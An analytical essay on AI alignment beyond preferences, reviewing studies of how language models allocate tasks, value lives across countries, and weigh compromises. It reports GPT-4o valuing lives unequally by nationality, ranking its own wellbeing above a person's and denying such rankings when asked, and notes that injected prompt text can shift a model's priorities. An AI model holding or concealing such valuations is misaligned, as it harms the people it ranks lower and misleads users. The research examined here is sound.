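Suppose people ask a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape. One answer says it is probably nothing, and the other tells them to see a doctor this week, which may save someone's life. If every judge finds the first answer more pleasant and would pay to get it, all the methods above favour it when they work as intended. Adding up preferences more accurately cannot help here, because the judges prefer the answer that is worse for them.

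Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong foundation for training AI systems. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and may form different ones in another context. The Bradley–Terry formula treats people's mistakes as random, but they are often systematic, as when the wording of a question changes someone's choice. A single score also assumes that people can trade all their values against one another. And some judgements are not personal preferences. Someone who follows an instruction to pick the less harmful answer is applying a standard, and may like the other answer more.

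Tan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system meet standards suited to its role and agreed on by the people it affects. A standard for health advice could require a chatbot to recommend seeing a doctor about a changing mole, even if the user doesn't want to hear it. Different systems could follow different standards, so people would not need to agree on one ranking of everything.

This deals with the mole better than any count of preferences, but developers still have to combine people's judgements. People will disagree about what a standard requires, and a developer who asks them which of two answers meets it better is collecting comparisons again. Their disagreements may be narrower, since judges with different tastes can often agree on whether an answer is true. Standards can also conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in Anthropic's data, and someone then has to decide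 which takes priority.

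## Language models that hand out work

A company may train a language model to write answers that people like, and a customer may then ask it to share out shifts, grants or appointments. Few customers will specify a social welfare function first. If a customer tells the model only to be fair and efficient, its training determines how much weight each goal gets.

Three studies looked at which objectives models follow when they hand out work. None tested a model released after September 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

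### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 20 language models in charge of work in an imaginary town. Each model acts as mayor and assigns tasks one at a time to 12 workers, which are smaller language models. The tasks are maths problems and questions that take several steps of research. A worker earns a commission for each task it receives, even if it fails. The mayor can give a failed task to another worker.

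The researchers built 63 simulations of 50 tasks each and grouped the tasks so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a simulation. Giving those workers most of the tasks raises output but leaves the others with little to do.

Each mayor's score is

score = (1 − Gini) × return on cost

Return on cost is the number of correct answers divided by what they cost to produce. The cost of an answer is its length divided by the speed at which the worker writes, so it is roughly computing time. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the mayor has shared out the tasks. If the n workers have received x₁ to xₙ tasks, it is

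Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2n² × average number of tasks)

If k of the 12 workers share the tasks equally and the rest get none, fairness (1 − Gini) is k/12. A fairness of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as splitting the tasks equally among six workers and giving the other six none. The score is similar to the one in the AI Economist, which multiplies equality by productivity.

The researchers also tested some simple rules. A fairness-first rule gives each task to the worker who has had the fewest, and an efficiency-first rule picks from the few workers with the highest return so far.

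| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Both rules scored higher than all 20 models, and the fairness-first rule takes a few lines of code. Random assignment scored higher than all but five of the models.

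All the models shared out tasks less equally than random assignment did, and got a higher return. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, by which they mean that the models put the group's productivity ahead of equality.

But the models were not very productive. The highest return any of them achieved was 69, little more than half that of the efficiency-first rule. One reason may be that the mayor starts with a table of each worker's results on general tests, which does not show what the workers cost. The correlation between these results and the mayor's assignments was 0.80 for GPT-5-High and 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. A worker with excellent test results may be slow. A mayor that keeps choosing that worker might be trying to get the answers right, but the benchmark would record low efficiency and high inequality.

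The models also had more guidance than the word "default" suggests. The prompt included an instruction to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and the models saw the return on cost and the Gini coefficient after every assignment. The benchmark therefore shows how models interpret an instruction to pursue two goals without specifying their relative weights.

### Output and the workers' welfare

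Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that a high score would require both, but the two most one-sided rules scored highest. For a smaller example of what the product rewards, suppose a mayor has 12 tasks for Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe, who always succeed but need one, two and six hours per task respectively.

| Tasks for Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe | Fairness | Tasks per hour | Score | Total tasks received | Sum of square roots |
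|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 6.0 |

Giving everything to Xenia scores the same as sharing equally. No split scores higher than the second row, where Zoe gets nothing.

The ranking of the models also depends on giving fairness and efficiency equal weight. If we take the square root of each allocator's average fairness before multiplying it by efficiency, inequality matters less. The efficiency-first rule then scores highest overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 replaces DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the best model.

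The last two columns show why "utilitarian" is a misleading label. Shi and colleagues treat the number of tasks a worker receives as that worker's welfare. By this measure, the three workers' total welfare is always 12, however the mayor divides the tasks, so a utilitarian sum gives no reason to favour Xenia. If each extra task adds less to a worker's welfare than the one before, as it does when welfare is the square root of the number of tasks, the sum is highest when everyone gets four.

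A mayor who maximised the total number of tasks received might even look for bad workers. Suppose Zoe failed at everything. If the mayor gave her each task before passing it to Xenia, the workers would receive 24 tasks and 24 commissions instead of 12.

Efficiency measures what the town gets out of the workers. Favouring Xenia could maximise total welfare if other residents gained enough from the finished work, but the simulation does not include their welfare. Return on cost is also a ratio, so completing 20 tasks in 30 hours scores higher than completing 40 in 80 hours, although the town gets half as much done. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these models favour workers who are productive or look productive on paper.

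### Short answers and the threat of dismissal

Shi and colleagues also report that models become more utilitarian when they have to explain each choice in one short sentence. Their detailed results for nine models support only part of this claim, because the shorter explanations made the models less fair but not more productive overall. Fairness fell in eight of the nine, and the average went from 0.48 to 0.41. Return on cost fell in four, and its average hardly changed, from 55.1 to 54.3. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS did worse on both measures, with fairness falling from 0.45 to 0.26 and return from 69 to 47.

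The researchers then tried to influence ten of the models with a message in the prompt. One message warned the mayor that unfairness could lead to dismissal, and another said that fairness could strengthen the mayor's position. Each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered the return on cost by six or seven points. Two gentler messages, about justice and the team's shared values, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

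Shi and colleagues infer that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began "You must be fair", while the gentler messages gave no order, so the models may simply have followed the order. Testing the order without a threat or promise would help separate the two explanations.

A short message can greatly change a model's priorities. With the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. An operator can therefore use the prompt to shift a model's balance between fairness and return, but so can anyone else who can add text to the prompt.

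### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can also infer a model's objective from its answers to many questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 but chose $10,000 over the car. When the sum was $3,000, it chose whichever option came first. The researchers treat this as indifference, so GPT-4o's answers imply that it values the car at about $3,000.

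They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and adjusted the curves to fit the choices. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

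U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two groups of lives can be exchanged for each other when their utilities are equal. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life has the same utility as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries at a rate of roughly ten to one. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium reads their results as valuing a Nigerian life at about 20 American ones, with Nigerians at the top of the ranking and Americans at the bottom. GPT-4o's answers also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, measured in quality-adjusted life years. When asked directly, the model may deny ranking countries at all.

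In the later version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices between pairs left out of the fitting, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. The utilities also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

As the paper points out, having a consistent utility function does not make a model utilitarian. Any complete ranking of a finite list of outcomes can be written as a utility function if it has no cycles, even if the ranking is selfish or racist. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally would exchange lives one for one.

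The size of the exchange rates is much less certain than the ranking. Since the curves use logarithms, a small change in utility can cause a large change in the rate. If the gap between Japan and the United States were 1.15 instead of 2.3, the rate would fall from ten to about three. Two versions of a question could therefore produce very similar utilities but quite different exchange rates.

The wording is also ambiguous. The question asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and an option that mentions people saved in Japan does not mean that anyone in America will die. So the model may be comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save. Even someone who values all lives equally might consider news that a person has survived a deadly illness better if it comes from a country where survival is rarer.

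In an informal rerun with the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about six American lives. When each option also stated who would die, the ratio fell to about 1.7. Letting models reason before they answer reportedly also brings the ratios closer to one.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They did not specify the state of the rest of the world, so each model could answer from a different starting point. They mention this mainly as a difficulty for comparing models, but it also affects comparisons between countries within one model.

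Arctotherium has since repeated the exercise with a similar method. This can show whether a ranking persists, but not whether a model would act on it when deciding who lives. Still, even a rate of 1.7 would be a serious fault in a system that allocated donor livers.

### Replacing a model's preferences

A buyer who dislikes one model's preferences may not find different ones by changing supplier. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

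The researchers instead tried to replace the preferences of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger language model played six citizens, using profiles based on American census data, and each citizen voted. The researchers then trained the small model to match the votes. On questions not used in training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73% to 91%.

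This at least lets people decide openly whose preferences a model should follow. But the training target is the share of citizens who vote for each outcome, which again leaves out how much each citizen has at stake. The votes are also simulated by a language model, whose own leanings may affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and a town could use the same training method with real residents' votes.

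### A compromise between three groups

A town choosing an objective for a model might first want to know which one people find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product in *Intuitions of Compromise*. They asked American adults to imagine advising a health department on proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or lower the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

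Suppose one proposal cuts the cost of a visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, and another cuts it by $51 for everyone.

| Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The first proposal has the highest sum and the second has the highest product. When the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product, 17% matched the sum, and the rest matched a third proposal. When shown charts, participants chose the proposal with the highest product 67% to 76% of the time. A chart designed to display the sum did not persuade them to favour the sum.

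The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of answers given without a chart matched it, compared with 64% to 76% of those given with one.

Moore and colleagues see the results as evidence that people think of compromise as an agreement between groups rather than a total to maximise. But their sum treats amounts of dollars, days or years as utilities. Someone who thinks the first dollars saved matter more than later ones could choose $51 for everyone and still be a utilitarian. The researchers note that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. In the example, those sums are 9.2 for the first proposal and 11.8 for the second. The choices therefore cannot distinguish people who want an agreement from people who add up utilities that rise logarithmically.

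The word "compromise" may also have led participants to look for something every group could accept. They might have supported the sum more if they had been asked which proposal would do the most good.

People's choices seem to reflect more than concern for the worst-off group. When the product and maximin disagreed, most support went to the product. The product also did better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, except where the penalty's size led both rules to the same proposals in every case.

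The sum and the product will often lead to the same decision. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to moral dilemmas in which each consideration for or against an action had a weight. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. In randomly generated scenarios with three groups and three proposals, they disagreed about 17% of the time. An agent making thousands of decisions a day could therefore decide many of them differently depending on which rule it used.

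The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of how to calculate each rule. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal favoured by the product rule even more often than people did. But in the scenarios built from savings of 1, 51 and 101, it often failed to choose the proposal that both rules ranked best, and it did no better than chance in three of the four versions of the task. It did better in scenarios with more varied numbers. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout.

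GPT-4 therefore seems not to have calculated either rule reliably. Its answers favoured spreading benefits, whereas the mayors in Shi and colleagues' simulations concentrated work on a few workers. The studies used different models, but they also gave different instructions, since one asked for a compromise and the other put the model in charge of completing a project. If the instructions explain the difference, an operator could unintentionally change a model's objective by describing the job differently.
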